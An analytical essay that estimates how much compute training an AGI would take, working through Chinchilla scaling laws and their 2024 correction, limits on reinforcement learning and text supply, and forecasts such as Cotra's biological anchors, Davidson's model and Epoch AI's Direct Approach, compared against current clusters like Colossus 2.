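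Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain more closely. They store each connection beside the circuit that uses it and compute only when an artificial neuron fires. Cannell expects them to be the next phase of computing. The largest machine in the survey, China's Darwin Monkey, has over two billion neurons and 100 billion synapses and draws about 2,000 W. At the same power per synapse, a machine with 10¹⁴ synapses would draw 2 MW, a hundred thousand times as much as the brain. No neuromorphic chip can run a leading language model, and the largest language models built for such hardware are a hundred to a thousand times smaller than those in ordinary use. Optical chips, which multiply with light, are no further along and would still have to get their weights from electronic memory.

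A chip doesn't have to fetch its weights if the manufacturer builds them into its circuits. Wright and colleagues describe the HC1, a chip from the start-up Taalas with Llama 3.1 8B wired into it. It reportedly generates about 10,000 tokens a second for each user, ten times as fast as a GPU and with a tenth of the power. Another design, only proposed so far, is projected to improve energy efficiency a thousandfold. Wright and colleagues also want to build whole models into materials such as a block of patterned glass, but they support this only with rough calculations. The HC1 shows that a cheap, fast chip can run a small finished model. However, its owner can't replace the model with a better one, and an AGI on such a chip could learn only through whatever changeable memory the designers added. The key-value cache still needs ordinary memory.

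Software can partly make up for limited GPU memory in training. *MegaTrain* (2026) describes a system that trains models with over 100 billion parameters on one GPU. It keeps the parameters in the computer's main memory and streams them through the GPU layer by layer, fetching the next ones while the GPU works on the current ones. The paper concludes that training large models depends less on the GPU's capacity than on how memory and computation are organised. This is true of fitting a model on the hardware, but processor speed still limits how quickly it can be trained. An RTX 5090 running at its full 32-bit speed would need 90 years to train GPT-3, even if it never had to wait for data.

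## What scaling laws say about training compute

The time a machine needs to train a model depends on how much arithmetic the training requires. Scaling laws are formulas that relate the amount of arithmetic to how well the trained model predicts text. Researchers fit them to many small training runs and then use them to plan large ones.

During pretraining, the main stage of its training, a language model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Scaling laws predict the average loss. An average loss of 2 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%.

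### Kaplan's laws and Chinchilla

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that each tenfold increase in training compute cut the loss by about 11%, provided that the model's size and the amount of text grew too. The models tested had up to 1.5 billion parameters. The shape of the network hardly mattered, and changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect.

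"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) implied that developers should spend extra compute mostly on larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Companies followed this principle and built larger and larger models, training most of them on about 300 billion tokens, whether they had 175 billion parameters, like GPT-3, or 530 billion.

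Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate. They attribute their disagreement with Kaplan's team partly to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. The learning rate should shrink during a run, but Kaplan's team used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made the shorter runs look worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length. Most of Kaplan's models were also much smaller than theirs.

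Hoffmann's team tested its conclusion by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters and was trained on over four times as much text. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a test of school and university subjects, more than seven points above Gopher. It also takes a quarter of the compute to run.

### The formula

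Hoffmann and colleagues describe the loss of a finished model as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, since nobody can know exactly which word a writer will choose next. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fit to their results. The second and third terms together are the reducible loss.

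The training compute in FLOP is roughly

C = 6ND

because processing a token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, they give

reducible loss = 0.083 + 0.163 = 0.247

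Training it took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. If the model and the text both become ten times as large, the compute rises a hundredfold and

reducible loss = 0.038 + 0.086 = 0.124

A hundred times the compute therefore halves the reducible loss. The total loss falls only from 1.94 to 1.81, which raises the typical probability of the right token from 14% to 16%.

The constants later turned out to be wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of the dots in a published chart and found that the formula fitted them badly. Hoffmann's team had averaged the formula's errors instead of summing them, so the fitting program stopped too early. Rounding β for publication made the fit worse. The corrected constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

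| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss, 2022 constants | Reducible loss, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.247 | 0.157 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.124 | 0.069 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.062 | 0.030 |

The correction matters more for the amount of text. At Chinchilla's scale, the original constants give about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones give about 20, the ratio that Hoffmann's team used and that its two other methods gave. For a model with ten trillion parameters, the size Barak considered, the faulty fit gives a training compute of 8.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and one of the other methods gives 1.75 × 10²⁸. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of text to parameters stays almost constant as compute grows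 because α and β are nearly equal.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. However, developers often train a small model on far more text so that it needs less compute to run. By the corrected formula, a model half the size of Chinchilla could match its loss for about 30% more training compute. At 4 bits per parameter, it would take up 17.5 GB and fit on one RTX 4090, while Chinchilla would need two. Extra training compute in a data centre can therefore make a model small enough for a home computer. But a model a quarter of Chinchilla's size would take about five times the compute, and one with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could never match Chinchilla's loss, however much text it was trained on.

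### How much compute real models took

C = 6ND gives the training compute of any model whose size and amount of training text are public. Epoch AI estimates it for the others. The last column of the table shows how long Colossus 2 would take to train each model at 8.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which is 40% of its 8-bit peak.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.2 × 10²³ | 6 minutes |
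| Chinchilla (2022) | 5.9 × 10²³ | 11 minutes |
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 2 × 10²⁵ | 6 hours |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 7 days |
| Model with ten trillion parameters | 1.75 × 10²⁸ | 230 days |

These times are idealised, since a small model could not keep hundreds of thousands of chips busy. At the 11% utilisation reported in xAI's memo, existing hardware would take 2.3 years to train the largest model, which is still within the few years that count as enough. Barak doubts whether anyone would pay for it, but that is a separate question from whether the hardware could do it.

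The formula is less certain at this scale. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the formula fits the original runs well but predicts the loss of larger runs less accurately the further it extrapolates. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP uses four orders of magnitude more compute than Chinchilla. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) shows that the formula's constants still depend on whether one measures errors in the loss or in its logarithm. One rival formula, in *Skaling* (2026), did only slightly better than Chinchilla's on the most distant predictions in one full set of runs.

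### From loss to ability

Even a perfect formula for the loss would not be enough to work out how much compute AGI needs. The reducible loss falls smoothly as compute grows, and the formula does not indicate when a model becomes able to do a job or make a discovery. Finding that point would require knowing whether a low enough loss produces AGI at all and, if so, how low it must be.

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, while an ability may depend on a small part of it, so a lower loss doesn't guarantee a better score on every test. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher in every category of The Pile, a large text collection, but it scored 32% on MMLU's college mathematics questions and Gopher scored 37%, though that difference could be chance.

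*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. As the loss fell, scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39%). On the rest, scores jumped suddenly, got worse, rose and then fell, or followed no clear trend. Small experimental choices could change the pattern. Scores on a test of common sense moved erratically in one laboratory's experiments but followed a clear scaling law in another's. On a test of conversation, which of two training datasets was better depended on whether the researchers measured loss on web pages or on computer code.

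Some of this disorder comes from comparing models trained on different texts. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites research in which loss tracked ability closely as long as the training data stayed the same, even when the models' design and size changed. In line with this, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that, for models trained on records of human games, the split between model size and data that gave the lowest loss also gave close to the best scores on puzzles. But developers often change their training data, and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially in ability.

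A common shortcut for predicting test scores is to use an S-shaped curve that relates them to average loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) criticises this method as too rigid because it assumes that average loss alone is enough to predict the score on every task.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) relate pretraining compute to benchmark scores without using loss. They collected scores for about 7,000 model versions and estimated, for each level of pretraining compute, the score that only the best 2% exceed. Most of these versions had been trained further after pretraining, so the estimate shows what developers can achieve with a given amount of pretraining compute. For 10²⁴ FLOP, it is 56% on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and 54% on a set of difficult mathematics problems.

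On four of six tests, a curve fitted to older models predicted this upper limit well for the next group of models, with mathematics the main exception. Between the earliest and latest models in the data, the limit for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on the mathematics problems, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Newer small models are often trained on far more text, so some of the gain comes from extra compute. Still, the contrast suggests that a small model can learn to reason well about mathematics more easily than it can store broad knowledge. This supports the view that a gaming computer is enough, because a program can look up facts on a disk or the internet.

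### A threshold at 90% on MMLU-Pro

People have nonetheless tried to estimate a threshold for AGI from test scores. In 2022, Boaz Barak looked at BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks scored so that 100 points means near-perfect performance. On one group of tasks, scores had risen by about 4 points for every tenfold increase in model size. At that rate, going from 20 points to 80 would require a model fifteen orders of magnitude larger. But scores had risen much faster than the trend with PaLM, the largest model, which had half a trillion parameters. The researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein roughly guessed that 1 to 10 trillion parameters would give expert performance on 80% of the tasks. Barak's own estimate, which he called extremely rough, was models at least 10 to 100 times as large as those of the time.

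In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) treats a score of 90% on MMLU-Pro as a stand-in for AGI and fits an S-shaped curve of score against training compute. The curve reaches 90% at about 10²⁵ FLOP and 95% at about 5.6 × 10²⁵. Because reaching 95% takes over five times as much compute as reaching 90%, he concludes that scale alone is no longer the path to AGI.

The curve is based on two models, and their positions on it are doubtful. Shukla puts Llama 3 70B at about 10²⁴ FLOP, but Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which by C = 6ND takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. He puts Claude 4.1 at about 10²⁵ FLOP, but Anthropic has never published a figure. If his guess about Claude is right, the two models' training compute differs by less than a factor of two, which is too little to establish the curve's slope.

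He also applies the exponent 0.34 from Hoffmann and colleagues to compute, although in their formula it belongs to the number of parameters. When parameters and training text grow together, the reducible loss falls with compute at an exponent of only about 0.15. With that exponent, the curve would probably flatten more slowly, and reaching 95% would take more compute than he calculates.

Real models don't fit the thresholds well either. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice what the curve requires for 90%, but the 2024 paper introducing MMLU-Pro reports that GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, scored only about 64%. Grok 4 used roughly nine times the compute the curve requires for 95%, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured its score at 87%. Later models have scored higher than GPT-4 Turbo partly because of better training methods, which a curve based only on compute doesn't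 include.

The larger problem is that MMLU-Pro is a poor test for AGI. Its questions are multiple choice, with up to ten options each, so a model can answer them without finishing a long project, learning a new job or noticing its own mistakes. Shukla himself calls the test an imperfect stand-in. If a score of 90% did mean AGI, his curve would suggest that existing hardware is more than enough, since Colossus 2 could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about three hours. Otherwise, the curve describes progress on a test where models already score near the maximum, and it is little evidence of how much compute AGI needs.

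The flattening near the top is also weak evidence that models have stopped getting better, because no score can exceed 100%. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) warns that the shape of such a curve depends on a test's mix of easy and hard questions, which designers rarely plan. It compares success rates on tasks of fixed length with METR's time horizon, which has no maximum. In METR's formula with β = 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon completes 94% of one-hour tasks. Doubling the horizon raises that to 97%, and doubling it again raises it to 98.5%. Progress on one-hour tasks would appear to stall even though the length of tasks the model can handle had quadrupled.

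### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The formulas of Kaplan and Hoffmann cover only pretraining. Since 2024, developers have also put a great deal of compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful lines of reasoning more likely. Models trained this way can also use more compute at run time by reasoning longer before they answer.

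*How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, compares the gains from more reinforcement learning with those from more reasoning at run time. It uses charts OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model, on a mathematics contest. A hundredfold increase in reasoning at run time raised the score from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%, about half as many points, so matching the first gain would take a 10,000-fold increase.

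Ord then compared reinforcement learning and run-time compute with pretraining. Earlier research suggested that a thousand times more compute at run time improves performance about as much as a hundred times more compute in pretraining, which is roughly the increase from one GPT generation to the next. By his conversion rate, reinforcement learning compute would have to grow a millionfold to produce the same improvement.

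No existing hardware could supply a million times more compute for reinforcement learning. If half of Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP went into pretraining and half into reinforcement learning, as xAI suggested when it released the model, Colossus 2 at 40% utilisation could do a hundred times the pretraining in eleven months. It would need 9,000 years to do a million times the reinforcement learning. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning gave large gains at first because developers had used so little compute for it, and that the period when large gains took little compute is ending.

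Longer reasoning is easier to supply but adds to the cost of every answer. If an answer takes ten seconds and costs one cent, a thousand times as much reasoning costs $10 and takes almost three hours, or less if the model can work on several lines of thought in parallel. Ten dollars is a low price for a scientific discovery but far too much for answering a customer's question about a parcel.

Ord's estimate depends heavily on one early model and one contest, and the exchange rate may not be fixed, because reinforcement learning works better on a model with suitable pretraining. In the experiments with human games, more pretraining seemed to give reinforcement learning a better starting point. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) compares two models, only one of which was pretrained on examples of multistep work with software tools. That model trained more steadily in reinforcement learning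 and ended at a higher level. A developer who improves the starting point could therefore get more from the same amount of reinforcement learning.

Extra reasoning can also save compute elsewhere. When GPT-6 Astra played ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness, its run at maximum effort scored far higher than its run at low effort and cost about a third less, evidently because thinking longer about each move prevented many bad ones. If the price of a fixed amount of AI work keeps falling at least fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues expect, then in about five years an answer that uses a thousand times as much reasoning will cost no more than the original does today.

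*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) goes further than Ord, arguing that later training can only bring out abilities a model acquired in pretraining, so pretraining limits what the model can do. It notes that a small number of examples can get a model to reason step by step, which suggests that it already had the ability. This is convincing for training on a few examples, but it doesn't rule out that long reinforcement learning can build new abilities. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned superhuman chess by playing against itself, without any human games. However, much human work lacks anything like chess's perfect rules for deciding who won.

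### The supply of text

A larger cluster also needs more training data. In 2022, Barak already thought that developers had nearly used up the available text. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the public stock of human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens after adjusting for quality and repetition, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would be right for a model with 15 trillion parameters. Training it would take

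6 × 1.5 × 10¹³ × 3 × 10¹⁴ = 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP

which is almost exactly what Colossus 2 could do in a year at 40% utilisation. A cluster that already exists is therefore large enough to use up roughly all the public text in one long run. Further chips would bring less and less through pretraining of this kind, because the third term of the formula, B/D^β, stays the same when D can't grow. By the corrected constants, that term would be about 0.011, a seventh of its value for Chinchilla.

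Developers can stretch the supply by reusing text. Chinchilla's training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as new text, but that the benefit of further passes eventually disappeared. Four passes over 300 trillion tokens would allow a model four times as large and a training run sixteen times as long, although Epoch AI's estimate already allows for some repetition.

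The best way to divide compute between model size and amount of training text also depends on the kind of text. For Gopher's compute budget, the best model size was 40 billion parameters in a fit to one collection of web pages and 73 billion in a different kind of fit to another. Besiroglu and colleagues mention a study in which the best number of tokens per parameter was lower for better text, so choosing better text can partly replace using more of it.

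Barak suggested turning to video, images and interactive simulations. Genewein and colleagues think models may get past a data shortage fairly smoothly by learning from their own interactions with simulations and the real world. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* describes early work of this kind. The developers turned ordinary multistep texts into examples of tool use, generated more examples in artificial environments, and reused records of the model's own attempts during reinforcement learning. Before they added such data, the model did much worse than a rival Qwen model on most tests of multistep work, even after training on difficult reasoning problems. The added data closed much of the gap.

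Generating training data requires compute instead of human writing. A model needs about 2 FLOP per parameter to produce a token, a third of what it takes to train on one, so generating a new token and training on it once takes only a third more arithmetic than training on an existing token. If nine out of ten attempts are wrong and have to be discarded, the total rises to more than four times the arithmetic of training on existing data. This is practical in mathematics and programming, where a program can check which attempts are correct. For work that only an experienced person can judge, good examples may run out well before chips do.

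## Forecasts of the training compute AGI would take

Scaling laws alone can't give the training compute that AGI requires, so Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated it from biology. She chose several biological quantities that might be comparable to training an AI, converted each into FLOP, and estimated when a company could afford that much compute. Holden Karnofsky, then her colleague at Open Philanthropy, explained the method to lay readers on his blog, Cold Takes, and called it the forecast he found most informative, with some caveats.

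Cotra estimates the compute needed to train "transformative AI", which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. An AI that could do all human intellectual work would presumably qualify, but one that could not do all of it might qualify too. Her figures assume the algorithms of 2020.

### The computation in a human lifetime

Cotra's simplest anchor is the computation that a brain performs while a person grows up. She uses Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and assumes that people take about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach their most productive age:

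10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the 10²⁴ FLOP estimated for a human brain over a lifetime. Colossus 2 at 40% utilisation could do 10²⁴ FLOP in 19 minutes. Carlsmith's main range for the brain gives between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP for a lifetime, and Grok 4's training exceeded the top of that range. Only a much higher estimate for the brain would put a lifetime's compute above Grok 4's. The one Dettmers proposed in 2015 gives 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times Grok 4's total.

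If Carlsmith is roughly right, AI companies already do more arithmetic in one training run than a person's brain does while growing up. Existing data centres could then easily train an AGI if somebody found a learning algorithm that was as efficient as the brain's and ran well on the chips. The calculation doesn't show that anyone is close to finding one. Training GPT-4 took twenty lifetimes of computation, yet it still couldn't do most jobs, which suggests that its algorithm learns much less from each operation than a brain does.

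Cotra doesn't think 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough either. GPT-3 trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game *StarCraft II*, played for 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also start with useful knowledge from evolution, such as a rough sense of how objects behave. She therefore raised the figure a thousandfold, an increase she calls somewhat arbitrary, to a median of 10²⁷ FLOP.

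In a second adjustment, she ruled out the lowest values and discounted the next ones, which raised the median to 10²⁸ FLOP. AlphaStar had used about 10²³ FLOP and cost only about $1 million to train. If that much compute, or a little more, had been enough for transformative AI, she would have expected some company to have built it. This argument is stronger now that companies have trained models with over a thousand times as much compute as AlphaStar. Anyone who still thinks a lifetime's computation is enough has to believe, as Byrnes does, that the right algorithm hasn't been found.

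### From half a minute of experience to all of evolution

Three of Cotra's other anchors assume a neural network of roughly the brain's power and estimate its training compute as

training FLOP = F × H × n

F is the computation the model performs per second of experience. Cotra sets it at about 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain, because she expects human-designed models to be less efficient than the brain. The number of training examples, n, grows with the model's size, which she puts at about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. H is the effective horizon, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse.

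A language model that predicts the next token can find out at once whether it was right. Someone who learns to run a company may wait years to find out. Cotra calls H her biggest source of uncertainty, and uses median horizons of about half a minute, nine hours and one year. Her result for nine hours implies about 10¹⁴ examples:

10¹⁶ FLOP per second × 32,000 seconds × 10¹⁴ examples ≈ 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP

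A job that takes months doesn't necessarily require a horizon of months. Trainers can reward steps that they expect to help later. OpenAI's program for the game *Dota 2* could learn with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game takes about twenty, because its skill in fast fights made up for its mediocre strategy.

In one of Cotra's calculations, a fixed share of the training examples goes to the shortest skills, the same share of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on. If the share is 80%, the effective horizon is 15 minutes. If it is 20%, the effective horizon is 4.4 years, and training takes about 150,000 times as much compute.

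The genome anchor assumes that an AGI needs only about 750 million parameters, as many as the human genome has bytes, but that each training example lasts years. Cotra doubts that researchers could soon design such a compact learner. She points out that a mouse's genome is about as large as a person's. If genome size determined the cost of training, about $2 million would have been enough to train a model with a tenth of a mouse's brainpower to pick up new video games as people do, but nobody had built such a model.

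The highest anchor is the computation in all animal brains since neurons first appeared. Cotra assumes that 10²¹ creatures were alive at a typical moment, each with the brainpower of a tiny worm, about 10⁴ FLOP/s. Over some 10¹⁶ seconds, that makes

10²¹ × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

She considers it 90% likely that this much compute would be enough. Evolution involved more animals than an efficient search would need, because populations grew as large as their food supply allowed. However, the figure leaves out the compute needed to simulate a world for the animals to live in.

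The table compares the medians with the estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4, the largest published estimate of training compute available for this comparison. The last column assumes 40% utilisation.

| Anchor | Median FLOP | Cotra's weight | Orders of magnitude above Grok 4 | Time on Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, adjusted | 10²⁸ | 5% | 1.3 | 4 months |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | 4.3 | 360 years |
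| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 6.8 | 110,000 years |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 7.8 | 1.1 million years |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | 11.3 | 3.6 billion years |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 14.3 | 3.6 trillion years |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even evolution's total compute would not be enough. GPT-6 Astra probably took more compute than Grok 4. If OpenAI trained it on 100,000 B300s for three months at 40% utilisation, it took 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and every gap is half an order of magnitude smaller than for Grok 4.

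The median estimates span thirteen orders of magnitude, so a hundredfold faster computer matters only if the compute AGI needs is near the low end of that range. A data centre a hundred times as fast as Colossus 2 could supply the short-horizon median in under four years, but would need over a thousand years to supply the genome median.

To turn compute estimates into dates, Cotra forecast three trends. According to Epoch AI, she assumed that algorithms would become twice as efficient every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. From these trends, she estimated an 8% chance that transformative AI would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. She chose 2050 as a round median.

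### Why people need so little training

Byrnes and Karnofsky disagree about how much computation training takes compared with running the finished system. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes estimates that a brain uses about 20 times as much computation growing from a newborn into a 20-year-old engineer as it does in one year of engineering. Karnofsky puts the equivalent ratio for AI at several hundred million, apparently by extrapolating from language models.

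For a language model, the ratio depends on how much text it learns from. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP, and running it takes about 2N per token, so

ratio = 6ND / 2NT = 3D / T

where T is the number of tokens the model processes in a year of work. At 10,000 tokens an hour around the clock, T is 88 million. GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens make its ratio about 10,000. A model with 400 trillion parameters, four times as many as the brain has synapses, would need 8 × 10¹⁵ tokens at Chinchilla's 20 per parameter. Its ratio would be about 270 million, close to Karnofsky's figure.

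That much text would take 90 million years to process at human speed, while a person can become an engineer in two decades. According to Byrnes, the researcher Carl Shulman thinks a brain-sized network would ideally learn for millions of years too. On his account, people stop much earlier because early humans would have died long before then.

Byrnes sees some truth in Shulman's account but doubts that it explains most of the difference. He thinks the brain's memory is much smaller than its number of synapses suggests. If it amounts to 10 billion parameters of one byte each, Chinchilla's rule implies 2,300 years of text rather than millions. He also thinks that Shulman's account fits poorly with the way people's skills plateau, and that the cortex learns too differently from a language model for Chinchilla's formula to apply.

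The formula gives another reason to agree with Byrnes. Twenty years of text at 10,000 tokens an hour is about 1.8 billion tokens. With the corrected constants, the formula predicts that a language model trained on only that much text would have a reducible loss of at least 0.86, more than five times Chinchilla's, however many parameters it had. So even a large brain would learn poorly with too little training if it worked like a language model. People also learn from sight, touch and their own actions, which may explain part of the difference, but they probably also have a better way to learn from each experience.

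If Byrnes's ratio holds for AGI and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is enough to run one, training it would take about 6 × 10²² FLOP, a fifth of what GPT-3 took. That would take 20 years on a single gaming card, or five weeks on two hundred cards if the program could divide the learning among them.

### Davidson's model

Tom Davidson's 2023 model adds the economic effects of AI to Cotra's approach. It measures progress in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. Davidson's best guess is that training AGI with 2022 algorithms would take 10³⁶ FLOP, about 2 billion times the compute used to train Grok 4. He takes this figure mostly from Cotra's anchors.

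*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* tentatively estimates that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022, would need a ten-thousandth as much effective compute as AGI. Its central estimate for 1% of tasks is 10³⁰ FLOP, a hundredth of the figure for 20%. In the model, these weaker systems attract investment and help design chips and algorithms, so progress speeds up before anyone reaches AGI.

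Davidson takes his central number from anchors that nobody can test yet, which is the main weakness of his forecast. His figure for the compute needed to automate 1% of tasks is easier to check, and it looks too high. John Crox, who updated the model in 2025, estimated that the systems of late 2024 took about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute to train and could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. The 2.5% is a guess from a range of 1% to 10%. Crox kept Davidson's gap of six orders of magnitude between automating 1% of tasks and automating all of them, and lowered the requirement for AGI to 2 × 10³² FLOP, which is 5.6 orders of magnitude more than Grok 4's training compute.

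### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, also from 2023, uses scaling laws rather than comparisons with the brain. Its central assumption is that a model is as competent as an expert at a task, such as writing a scientific paper, if people can't tell the model's work from the expert's.

The reducible loss measures how quickly a perfect judge could tell the difference. Each token gives the judge, on average, that much evidence, measured as a change in the natural logarithm of the odds. A judge who begins with even odds and wants to be 90% sure needs ln 9, or about 2.2, units of evidence. If the reducible loss is 0.01, that takes

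2.2 / 0.01 = 220 tokens

Because human judges are slower, Epoch AI multiplies the length of text by a slowdown factor with a median of 53.1, so a person would need about 11,700 tokens, the length of a fairly long paper. Reaching a reducible loss of 0.01 would take about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP by the corrected Chinchilla formula, which is 3.8 orders of magnitude more than Grok 4's training compute. The formula's faulty 2022 constants would give about 200 times as much.

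The slowdown factor, a guess about human judges, is the weakest input. Epoch AI calls it perhaps the most subjective of all, and used an internal poll to help choose its values because nobody had reliable measurements. The poll-based range runs from 9.84 at the 15th percentile to 290 at the 85th. In the example, the lower value raises the required compute about 10,000-fold and the higher one reduces it by about as much, so the two results differ by about eight orders of magnitude.

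Epoch AI treats the result as a soft upper bound, since a model might do excellent science in a style that anyone could recognise. It also assigns less probability to small compute requirements, because training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP had not produced transformative AI. Matthew Barnett, who helped develop the method, set his own estimate below the raw result for the first of these reasons. He centred it on about 10³² FLOP with the algorithms of 2023, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. That central figure is 5.3 orders of magnitude above the training compute of Grok 4.

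But indistinguishable text might also be too low a bar. A reader can't always tell whether a paper's results are true without repeating the experiments, so a model could learn to write convincing papers without being able to do the research.

### What the forecasts got wrong

Nobody can measure how much compute it takes to train an AGI until someone trains one, but Cotra and Davidson's forecasts of compute growth can already be checked. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) uses Crox's comparison of their assumptions with Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold.

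Cotra and Davidson were nearly right about spending and the price of computation. Their biggest error was underestimating algorithmic progress, which they put at about 30% a year, while Epoch AI puts it at 200%. They also made a smaller mistake by leaving out the growing length of training runs.

Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other input. She relied mainly on a study of image-recognition programs, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 program had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't directly optimise a system that nobody has built. Even without this adjustment, her rate would have been much too low. Astral Codex Ten's explanation is that matching the old program had become easy, with few savings left to find, while the most advanced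 models had more room for improvement.

The growth rate has a large effect on the dates. Cotra's medium-horizon median is eleven orders of magnitude above GPT-3's training compute. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it takes 20 years to reach that median, in 2040. At 10.7-fold a year, it takes 11 years, reaching it in 2031. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had criticised Cotra for using single values for such rates, which he thought made her forecast overconfident.

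Crox calculated that Epoch AI's growth rates alone move the AGI date in Davidson's model from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change, to 2030, came from Crox's lower requirement for AGI. Astral Codex Ten therefore overstates the effect of the growth rates when it reports that the model predicts AGI in 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers and concludes that one bad estimate can ruin a forecast.

The retrospective also seems to misjudge the short-horizon anchor. It rules the anchor out because existing AIs can already do tasks that take people seconds, and even hours, without being AGI. But METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can do, while Cotra's measures how much experience a model needs to learn from each example. Language models got most of their training from predicting one token at a time and can now do tasks that take people many hours. If anything, this makes short-horizon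 training look more promising.

Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, which moved her median ten years earlier, to about 2040. Her main reasons were a lower bar for what counts as transformative, the prospect of training with short horizons, and surprisingly fast progress. A reader of Astral Codex Ten notes that none of her changes simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress, the input that later proved most wrong.

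Cruder forecasts have sometimes come closer to the dates many people now expect. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that in about 2000, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, both predicted AGI in the late 2020s from estimates of the brain's operations per second. But Moravec used the same method in 1988 to predict AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he revised the date to 2040. Because the method has produced such different dates, the closeness of Kurzweil's and Legg's predictions to current expectations may be luck.

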